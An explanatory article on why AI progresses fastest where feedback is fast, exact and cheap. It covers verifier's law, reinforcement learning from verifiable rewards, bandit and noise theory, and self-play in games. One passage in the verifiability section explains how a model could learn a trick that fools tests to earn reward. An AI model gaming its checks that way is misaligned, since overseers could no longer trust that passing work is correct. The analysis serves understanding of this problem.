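# Fast and slow feedback as a cause of uneven AI progress

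## What feedback is and why its speed might decide where AI improves

Feedback is information about how good an attempt was that a learner can use to improve later attempts. A programmer who runs new code and sees an error message gets feedback within seconds. A city that builds a tram line may wait a decade to learn whether the line was worth its cost, and even then people will disagree. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have advanced fastest in computer programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can check a result easily and almost at once. Many researchers think the speed and exactness of feedback largely determine how quickly AI systems acquire a skill.

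If the speed of feedback determines where AI improves, a forecaster could look at a task before anyone trains a model on it and predict how soon AI will do it well. Progress in programming would also be a poor guide to progress in medicine or management.

### How language models learn

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers that take in text and produce a continuation of it. Developers build them in stages. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, lists three that made up the standard recipe at the start of 2025: pretraining, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. (Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI.)

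In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word at each point in an enormous body of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model slightly to make that word more probable in that context. Supervised finetuning works the same way on a smaller set of example answers, which teach the model to respond to requests. Feedback in both stages is immediate because the next word is already in the text. But it measures only how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, so a model can learn to continue a bad proof as readily as a good one.

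In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A complete attempt, from the first action to the score, is called an episode, and its score is called the reward. When the reward comes from human feedback, it reflects which answers people prefer. In 2025 developers added a stage that Karpathy calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is correct. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) dates this change earlier, to September 2024, when OpenAI released its model o1.

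Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier is a set of tests made from a dozen lists whose medians are already known. The model writes eight versions of the function, and each version is one episode. Six sort the list and return the middle element, which is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle elements. The other two handle both cases. The verifier runs all eight in under a second and gives a reward of 1 to the two that pass every test and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the choices behind the passing versions more probable, although nobody has shown the model a correct solution or explained its mistake. If all eight had failed, every reward would have been 0, and the rewards would not have shown which version came closest.

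Models trained on mathematics and programming puzzles without solutions to copy learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach failed. Karpathy thinks that earlier methods could hardly have taught these strategies, because nobody knows what the best chain of reasoning looks like for a language model, so the model has to discover for itself what works.

### Fast progress and its apparent limits

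The most striking recent case is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that mathematicians had solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). As recently as August, Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude could not resolve it.

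The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and no person could read it all. Instead, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let an error through.

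The usual measure of AI ability in programming is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, most often 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates by the research organisation METR that rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, but the upward trend is clear.

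Feedback in business is slow and hard to interpret. An owner who raises prices in January sees the effect on sales over many months, during which a competitor may open nearby or the economy may change. She cannot go back to January and try the old prices. Choosing a research direction is similar, since a promising line of work can look unproductive for years and the researcher never finds out what the alternatives would have yielded. Lee adds that goals at work often shift while people pursue them, and that colleagues may disagree at the end about whether someone did the job well.

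The limited evidence suggests that AI has made less headway in this second kind of work. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Riemann proof had a similar division of labour, at least at the start. Alpöge steered the search towards certain avenues and Claude developed the arguments, though he has said that Claude far surpassed him near the end. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening.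 His figures and METR's come from different tasks, however, so the gap alone does not show that missing feedback is the cause.

Some of the contrast in AI progress between programming and management may also reflect what researchers can measure. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's original description of its time-horizon tasks, in which METR acknowledges that a computer can score every one of them. METR also warned that the index behind its Anthropic estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Charting AI progress requires a verifier, as training a model by RLVR does, so skills without one hardly appear on the charts.

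### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement of the idea is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, from July 2025. Wei starts by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but moments to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to solve. Still others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

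Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, which the median function and the diet meet to very different degrees.

| Wei's condition | Median function | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | The definition of a median settles it | People weigh lifespan, body weight and enjoyment differently |
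| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Under a second | Years |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at the same time | Thousands of copies can run in parallel | Every trial needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution closely | Good, if the tests cover the awkward cases | Genes, exercise and lapses blur the result |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Pass or fail only | Average health scores allow a rough ranking |

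The median function does not meet the last condition, and neither do most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Wei answers that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score.

Wei argues that the conditions matter because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and it learns most when developers can make many of them and each carries a lot of information about what worked. A one-second check allows tens of thousands of consecutive rounds of trial and correction in a day, while a one-year check allows one round a year. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and improves on the best. It has worked on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

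He also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing slow work beforehand. An answer key makes it effortless to check answers to a competition problem, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. So a task that lacks fast feedback can gain it.

Wei's "law" is weaker than the name suggests. Nobody has a unit for verifiability or for ease of training, so "proportional" can only mean that the two rise together. His main evidence is that most benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But as he observes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI tends to solve tasks that are easy to verify, but it contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

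### Karpathy on what computers can automate

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar position from the history of computing. He argues that someone in the 1980s predicting which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a task was specifiable, meaning that a programmer could write down its rules, as with typing and bookkeeping. Developers can now state an objective and let training search for a neural network that achieves it, without knowing the rules. Karpathy therefore argues that we should now ask whether a task is verifiable. He requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). He thinks verifiability explains the "jagged" frontier of AI, with models that may surpass top experts in mathematics and code while they lag in creative and strategic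 work.

His notion of verifiability is looser than Wei's in that he includes the time people spend watching videos among the things AI can optimise. A computer can count that time, but people need not agree that more of it is better. His notion is also stricter, because it requires that the situation can start over, which Wei does not explicitly require. A shop owner, for example, gets an exact figure from her till every evening. That feedback has low latency, which is the time between an action and the arrival of its score. It also has a good deal of noise, which is variation that does not come from the quality of her decisions. And it is not repeatable, because she cannot reset the day and try it a thousand times in parallel.

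Karpathy returned to the theme in 2026, remarking that OpenAI's coding model could restructure a whole code base in an hour while the company's voice mode stumbled over silly questions. This illustrates verifiability less well than it seems to, because part of the difference comes from the models' age. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* notes that the people who see such blunders are using outdated models.

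### Sufficient, necessary or limiting

Discussions of feedback speed often treat three separate claims as one: that fast, exact feedback is enough for rapid progress, that it is necessary for rapid progress, and that its absence limits AI's effect on the world. Each can be true while the others are false, and different evidence would count against each.

According to Wei's law, AI will solve any task that is "possible to solve" and easy to check. Evidence against it would be a task that skilled people can do and a computer can score exactly within minutes, but on which models stall even after developers have made a serious effort to train them. The task must be one that people can do because, without an independent test of what is possible, a defender of the law could excuse every failure by calling the task impossible.

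The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time, may be a case where fast feedback wasn't enough. The score is exact and a run takes minutes, but when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, the best two achieved gains of only about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the human cost at roughly $2,500 for each 1%, a very uncertain figure that implies a gain of about 4% for $10,000. This is only modest evidence that AI needs more than fast feedback to improve, because volunteers had already made the easy gains, cutting the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR tested general-purpose models without first training them on the contest.

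The claim that rapid progress requires quick feedback is stronger than Karpathy's. He allows that a model may pick up an unverifiable skill by imitation, or by generalising from what it learned elsewhere, though he expects little from either. Rapid gains in a skill that has no quick check would be evidence against the stronger claim. For instance, experienced managers might compare business advice from successive models, without knowing which model wrote what, and find it improving as steeply as the models' code. Programming already gives some reason to doubt the claim. METR's estimates rose eightfold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, well before o1 and the turn to verifiable rewards, so imitation and human ratings must have been able to produce some progress.

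The claim about AI's effect on the world concerns what happens after a model has the skill. A model might acquire excellent medical judgement, but it could still take years for a trial to show that its drug works. Even the Riemann proof faced a slow check after the fast one. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, won't consider an award until the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof.

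This claim would be refuted if AI took over much of the work within a year or two in a field where outcomes take years to appear, and the results later held up. Slow adoption would not confirm it, because adoption can be slow for other reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, stress that safety and institutions limit its speed. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described firms as reluctant to hand over work even as METR's measurements climbed. If companies hesitate just as long over programming, where they can test the product the same afternoon, something other than slow feedback is holding them back.

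## Latency, noise, verifiability and cost: how each affects learning

Feedback can be poor because of high latency, noise, a high cost per score or low verifiability. When verifiability is low, there is no agreed, reliable way to tell whether an attempt was correct, so the score may reward the wrong thing. Each of these four faults affects learning differently, and a remedy for one can make another worse. In medicine and business they tend to occur together, and people often blame the whole difficulty on slowness.

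A hypothetical clinic must choose between two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A cures 55% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, but the clinic does not know this. It treats one patient a day and learns a year later whether that patient recovered.

### Latency

If learning requires S updates, each depending on the one before, and every score takes time L to arrive, then learning takes at least S × L. A thousand updates take about 17 hours if each score takes a minute, and 1,000 years if each score takes a year. Running more attempts in parallel makes each update better informed, but the learner still has to wait for the results of one update before making the next.

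McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far parallel attempts can help. Each update uses a batch of examples or attempts to estimate the direction in which to change the network. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already close to exact and extra attempts add almost nothing. The change happens around a "critical batch size", B_crit. If S_min is the smallest number of updates that can reach a given level of performance, and E_min is the smallest number of attempts, then their formula implies that with batches of size B:

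- updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)
- attempts needed = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Suppose S_min and B_crit are both 1,000, so E_min is a million. Raising the batch size from 1,000 to 100,000 then cuts the number of updates needed from 2,000 to 1,010, but raises the number of attempts from 2 million to 101 million. No batch size brings the number of updates below 1,000. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2, and it predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten.

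Large batches matter most for problems that a model rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from their identical scores. With 512 attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method called BroRL that increased the group size from 16 to 512. The model learns more from each round with the larger group, but the rounds still have to run one after another.

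A thousand updates is a realistic figure for language models. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) used 800 for mathematics and 200 for longer tasks at a computer terminal. Some training makes several updates from the same scores, so latency delays each round of scoring rather than each update. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a model to use tools, making 80 updates from 1,280 new attempts in each round. The whole run had 500 rounds, 640,000 attempts and 40,000 updates. If each round's scores had taken a year to arrive, the run would have lasted 500 years, not 40,000.

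The clinic needs far fewer than 500 rounds, because it already has both treatments and only has to find out which is better. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options whose average rewards it does not know. Its "regret" is the difference between the total reward it would have received by always choosing the best option and the total it actually received.

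Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that delay does limited damage in the stochastic version of the problem, where each option pays out according to fixed odds. They took a standard learning algorithm and gave it a queue of results for each option. Whenever the algorithm picks an option, it gets the next result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps choosing the same option until a result arrives. The algorithm therefore learns as though there were no delay, and the only extra loss comes from choices made during the wait:

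loss with delay ≤ loss without delay + the sum, over all options, of (gap to the best option × largest number of results outstanding)

The clinic treats one patient a day and waits a year for each result, so it never has more than about 365 results outstanding. Treatment B cures 5 percentage points fewer patients than A. The delay therefore leads to at most about 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 fewer cures, whether the clinic runs for ten years or a hundred.

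Delay does more harm in the adversarial version, where payoffs can change in any way, as if an opponent were choosing them. In this version, delay multiplies Joulani and colleagues' bound on the loss. If the loss without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for many standard algorithms, a delay of 99 rounds makes the bound ten times as large. A firm whose competitors respond to its prices probably faces a problem somewhere between the two versions.

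Joulani and colleagues could not rule out a better bandit algorithm. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, found one algorithm whose loss is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in both versions. In the stochastic version, the loss added by delay still does not grow with the number of choices. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) extends the additive result to problems where options share features, so that trying one gives information about others.

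A learner choosing from a fixed list can also manage with very few rounds of feedback. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) studies learners that see their results only at the end of each of M batches. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss over T choices grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million choices, this gives 1,000,000 with one batch, 10,000 with two and about 1,600 with four, compared with 1,000 when each result arrives before the next choice. Four well-planned batches therefore provide most of the benefit of feedback after every choice. Even four may be too many in medicine, because clinical practice often allows far fewer rounds than the theory calls for, as *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes.

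These results are consistent with the 1,000-year figure because the clinic is choosing between options it knows on the first day. A model learning to prove theorems has to find approaches that it could not have listed at the start, and the attempts worth making next depend on what it learned from the last ones. Latency therefore does modest harm when a learner is choosing between known options, but severe harm when it is building up a skill through many dependent steps.

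### Noise

Suppose the clinic gives each treatment to the same number of patients and compares the cure rates. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The standard formula for the number of patients per treatment is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

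Here p and q are the true cure rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.50, the formula gives about 1,560 patients per treatment, or 3,120 in all. At one patient a day, the clinic would need eight and a half years to treat them and one more year to see the last result. Noise therefore causes most of the wait, even though each result takes a year. If a thousand clinics pooled their patients, they could treat everyone within four days and have the answer in just over a year. Adding more clinics would not shorten the year's wait for the last result.

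The required number of patients is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points instead of 5 takes four times as many patients, about 6,270 per treatment. Good decisions in management or policy often improve the odds of success only slightly, so they are hard to learn from experience.

Errors in the recorded results make matters worse. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong outcome for a randomly chosen share e of patients. A treatment that cures a share p of patients then has a recorded cure rate of

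p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first term counts cures that the clerk recorded correctly, and the second counts failures recorded as cures. The e at the front of the simplified form is the same for both treatments, so it cancels in the comparison, and the gap between them shrinks from p − q to (1 − 2e)(p − q). Since the number of patients needed depends on one over the square of the gap, it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². The factor is approximate because the errors also change the formula's numerator slightly. If the clerk gets 10% of outcomes wrong, the clinic needs about 2,440 patients per treatment instead of 1,560. At 40% it needs about 39,200, and at 50% no number is enough because the records contain no information about the treatments.

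The same factor appears in machine learning theory. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives it for an algorithm that picks the best rule from a finite set using examples with randomly flipped labels. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the flips do not change which rule is best on average, but they bring the rules' scores closer together, so the algorithm needs more examples to separate them.

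In reinforcement learning, a checker can pass wrong answers (false positives) or fail correct ones (false negatives), and it may make one mistake more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that these mistakes multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, provided the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. If both rates equal e, the factor is again 1 − 2e.

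Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether a checker's mistakes only slow training or also change the final accuracy. In their mathematical model, a checker that passes correct answers more often than wrong ones eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, but takes longer. They also trained a small language model on Python problems, adding varying amounts of error to the checker's scores. The language model's accuracy on new problems rose when the checker still favoured correct answers and fell when it favoured wrong ones. This supports the mathematical model's prediction about whether accuracy rises or falls. It is weaker evidence for the prediction about final accuracy, which assumes unlimited training, because the experiment went through the data only twice.

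Unlike latency, noise can be overcome with more parallel attempts. McCandlish and colleagues theorize that the critical batch size is roughly the variance of the estimated direction divided by the square of the true signal. If errors halve the signal, the useful batch size roughly quadruples. Developers who can afford the extra attempts can therefore use noisy feedback without waiting much longer.

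### Cost

The number of trials a learner can afford is its budget divided by the cost of each trial. The sample-size formula then determines how small a difference it can detect. With a million dollars and trials that cost one cent each, an experimenter can run 50 million trials per option and detect a difference of about 0.03 percentage points. If each trial costs $10,000, the same money buys 50 per option. The smallest difference the experimenter can reliably detect is then about 26 points, such as a 76% success rate against 50%, and few new drugs or business plans are that much better than the alternative.

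Expensive feedback can be fast and exact. AI researchers can compare two reinforcement learning methods by training a model with each and measuring the results on the same test problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a study of this kind that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Single experiments took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, so the total was enough for only about 25 experiments of that size. A laboratory with 1,000 chips could finish one in under a day, but most university groups could not afford it. To deal with this expense, the researchers fitted a curve to the early part of training and used it to predict the rest. A final run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the prediction.

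High costs also make noise and latency harder to deal with. Reducing noise takes more attempts, and large batches reduce the number of updates only by using more attempts in total. In the batch-size example above, cutting the updates from 2,000 to 1,010 raised the number of attempts from 2 million to 101 million. This raises the total cost from $200 to about $10,000 at a hundredth of a cent per attempt, and from $200 million to about $10 billion at $100 per attempt.

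### Verifiability

When feedback is slow, noisy or expensive, spending more time or money brings the learner closer to the right answer, but when results are hard to verify, more data can lead the learner toward a wrong one.

Suppose the clinic stops waiting and instead asks patients on the day of treatment whether they are satisfied. Treatment B cures fewer people but is more pleasant, so 60% of its patients say yes, compared with 50% for A. With ten patients per treatment, the clinic would choose B about two times in three. With 100 patients per treatment it would choose B about 92% of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost always choose B. The feedback is now fast and costs almost nothing, but collecting more of it makes the clinic more confident in the wrong treatment.

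Statisticians describe this by splitting the expected error of an average into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

Bias is the difference between what the score measures on average and what the learner wants to know. More trials reduce the variance caused by noise but not the bias, so the error never falls below bias².

Human ratings of AI answers combine both problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of answers and a "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The model scores each answer, and a larger gap between two scores means that people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring one. Careless choices by raters add noise, which more ratings will average out. But if 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, more ratings will measure the split more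 exactly without settling which answer is better. And if most raters prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant truth, the reward model will learn to score the mistake higher. Liu and colleagues warn that training can exploit such weaknesses, so developers usually penalise the language model for departing too far from its original behaviour.

Training itself has a similar limit. Some methods use a "critic", a second network that predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Its predictions reduce noise, which makes small batches more useful. But when the critic is systematically wrong, it pushes updates in the wrong direction, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* points out that larger batches cannot make up for this.

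The boundary between a noisy checker and one that rewards the wrong thing can be sharp. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a checker that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones reverses learning, and accuracy falls towards zero. A checker can also reward the wrong thing while being right most of the time. Suppose it passes 90% of correct programs, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and every program that uses a particular trick to fool the tests. The trick earns a higher average reward than correct programs, so training will favour it once the model finds it. Rad and colleagues' reassuring result does not cover this case, because they assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

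### Weather forecasts and protein structures

AI forecasts the weather well even though the feedback is noisy. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly, and a good forecast for next week can still miss a storm. But forecasters learn within days what the weather was, and they largely agree on how to score a forecast. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the weather up to ten days ahead and beat the leading conventional model on most standard measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since 2025.

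The amount and speed of feedback made up for the noise. Weather services measure temperature, wind and pressure around the world whether or not anyone is training a model, so they provide an enormous number of scores at almost no extra cost. GraphCast learned from about four decades of past weather. During training, it predicted the next six hours from an archived state of the atmosphere, and the training program immediately compared the prediction with the archive, without waiting six hours for the outcome.

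Protein structure is an even clearer example of how an archive can remove latency. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years and a great deal of money, but the measurements are precise, and since 1971 researchers have stored the resulting structures in a public collection, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 of these structures. In a 2020 competition that used structures not yet made public, it predicted many of them about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

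Experimenters had already determined protein structures through slow, expensive work, so the training program could check any number of predictions against their results. The delay that limits an AI system is therefore the delay during training, which can be far shorter than the delay in the field itself. A forecast of AI progress based only on the speed of laboratory work would have been wrong about protein structure.

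An archive helps this much only if the stored answer can score any new attempt. A protein folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts, and tomorrow's weather does not depend on today's forecast. The clinic's records are less useful because they show how each patient did on one treatment, not how that patient would have done on the other. Similarly, a company's records do not show how the strategies it did not try would have turned out.

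The table below gives rough placements for eight tasks. Each entry describes a new real-world attempt at the task, with a note where an archive changes the placement.

| Task | Latency | Noise | Verifiability | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short function with good tests | Under a second | Very low | High | Far below a cent |
| Forecasting the weather ten days ahead | Ten days; none with an archive | High for one forecast, low over thousands | High | Very low, since services measure the weather anyway |
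| Predicting a protein's structure | Months or years; none with an archive | Low | High | High in the laboratory, almost nothing with an archive |
| Comparing two ways of training a large model | Hours to weeks | Low to moderate | High for the chosen test problems | Up to thousands of GPU-hours |
| Predicting an election four years ahead | Four years | High, with a single outcome | High | Almost nothing |
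| Writing an answer that people will rate | Seconds to minutes | High, since raters differ | Low where raters disagree or miss errors | Cents to dollars |
| Recommending a new diet to the public | Years | High | Moderate, since people value different outcomes | High |
| Choosing a company's strategy | Years | Very high | Low, since goals shift and colleagues disagree | Very high |

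## Self-play in games

In self-play, a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. A computer can score any sequence of moves in a board game almost instantly by applying the rules, so the system can produce as many scored games as its hardware allows. These games can include sequences that nobody has played before, whereas the records of a clinic or a company cover only what somebody has already tried. Because the feedback is fast, exact and endlessly repeatable, games show how far such feedback can take a learner and what it leaves out.

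### How AlphaZero learns

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo had learned largely by imitating millions of expert human moves. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Later that year it introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

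Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero works. It has a single neural network that takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each legal move and a number v. The number estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training repeats four steps:

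1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good positions so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network's v evaluates the position at the end of the simulation, unless the game is over there, in which case the rules do. The share of simulations that start with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
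2. The program chooses a move at random according to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that, for positions from the finished games, v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.

The fourth step reduces this quantity, where the sum runs over the legal moves:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

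The last term discourages very large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ. Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates v at 0.2, a slight advantage. The 800 simulations start with these moves 160, 560 and 80 times, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the player then loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and the second is 1.14. Training lowers v and shifts probability towards the second move. If p matched π, the second term would fall to 0.80, its minimum for this π.

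The search improves on the network because it looks ahead. Positions near the end of a game are easier to judge than earlier ones, and finished games have exact scores. Training the network on the search's results gives the next search better proposals to start from.

The search also eases credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions caused the final result. A lost game of chess yields a single −1, which doesn't show which moves were mistakes. The search gives the network a separate target for every move, taking only 40 milliseconds per move in chess. The final result ties the network's estimates to what wins games.

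AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, compared with several months of training for the version that beat Lee, according to Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input*. It then beat that version 100–0, as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports. After 40 days it beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor, by 89 games to 11, according to ZME Science. AlphaZero's results were as follows:

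| Game | Games of self-play | Total training time | Overtook | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | The AlphaGo that beat Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after its first three days |

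Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on human knowledge of their games. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions put Stockfish at a disadvantage. AlphaZero also won a longer match under conditions closer to those of a tournament, and DeepMind published the results in 2018.

AlphaZero's short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips, which played games in parallel and completed about 1,360 chess games a second. At 40 milliseconds a move, a 100-move chess game takes four seconds, so playing 44 million games one after another would take more than five years.

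### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

AlphaZero learned to beat Stockfish at chess without playing against it in training. This was possible partly because chess, like shogi and Go, is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, V. The first player has a strategy that earns at least V on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a strategy that keeps the first to V at most. If u(x, y) is the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies x and y, which may include random choices, then:

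max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = V

When two strategies achieve this, they form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players take each side equally often, any advantage of going first cancels out. A player who follows the equilibrium strategies then cannot lose on average against any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, q and s, then rock earns s − q on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns q − r. These add up to zero, so mixing the options equally breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each can be exploited, because an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 points a round.

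Self-play suits such games because a learner that reaches an equilibrium needs no information about its future opponents. However, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that the learner won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often breaks even against somebody who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. This limitation matters less in chess and Go, where weaker players make mistakes that lose them the game anyway.

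Simple self-play may never reach an equilibrium. A learner that only learns to beat its latest version can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In one of these, each player responds to the average of everything the other has played so far, so old strategies continue to influence its choices. Nobody has a comparable proof for a neural network playing Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions.

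The guarantee also disappears when there are more than two players, or when the players share some interests. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. A driver who has practised only with copies of herself may have learned to keep left perfectly, and will crash in a country where people keep right.

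### Cycles in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a two-player zero-sum video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. Strategies can beat one another in a cycle. An early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and investing in the economy may beat a player who builds too much defence. A program that trains only against its current self can go round such a cycle, losing the ability to beat a strategy once its opponent stops using it.

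DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) dealt with this in two ways. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, because random play in StarCraft would rarely find a workable strategy. It then trained in a league that kept old versions as opponents and included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. An exploiter only needed to find one attack that the main agents could not stop, and they then had to learn to stop it. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

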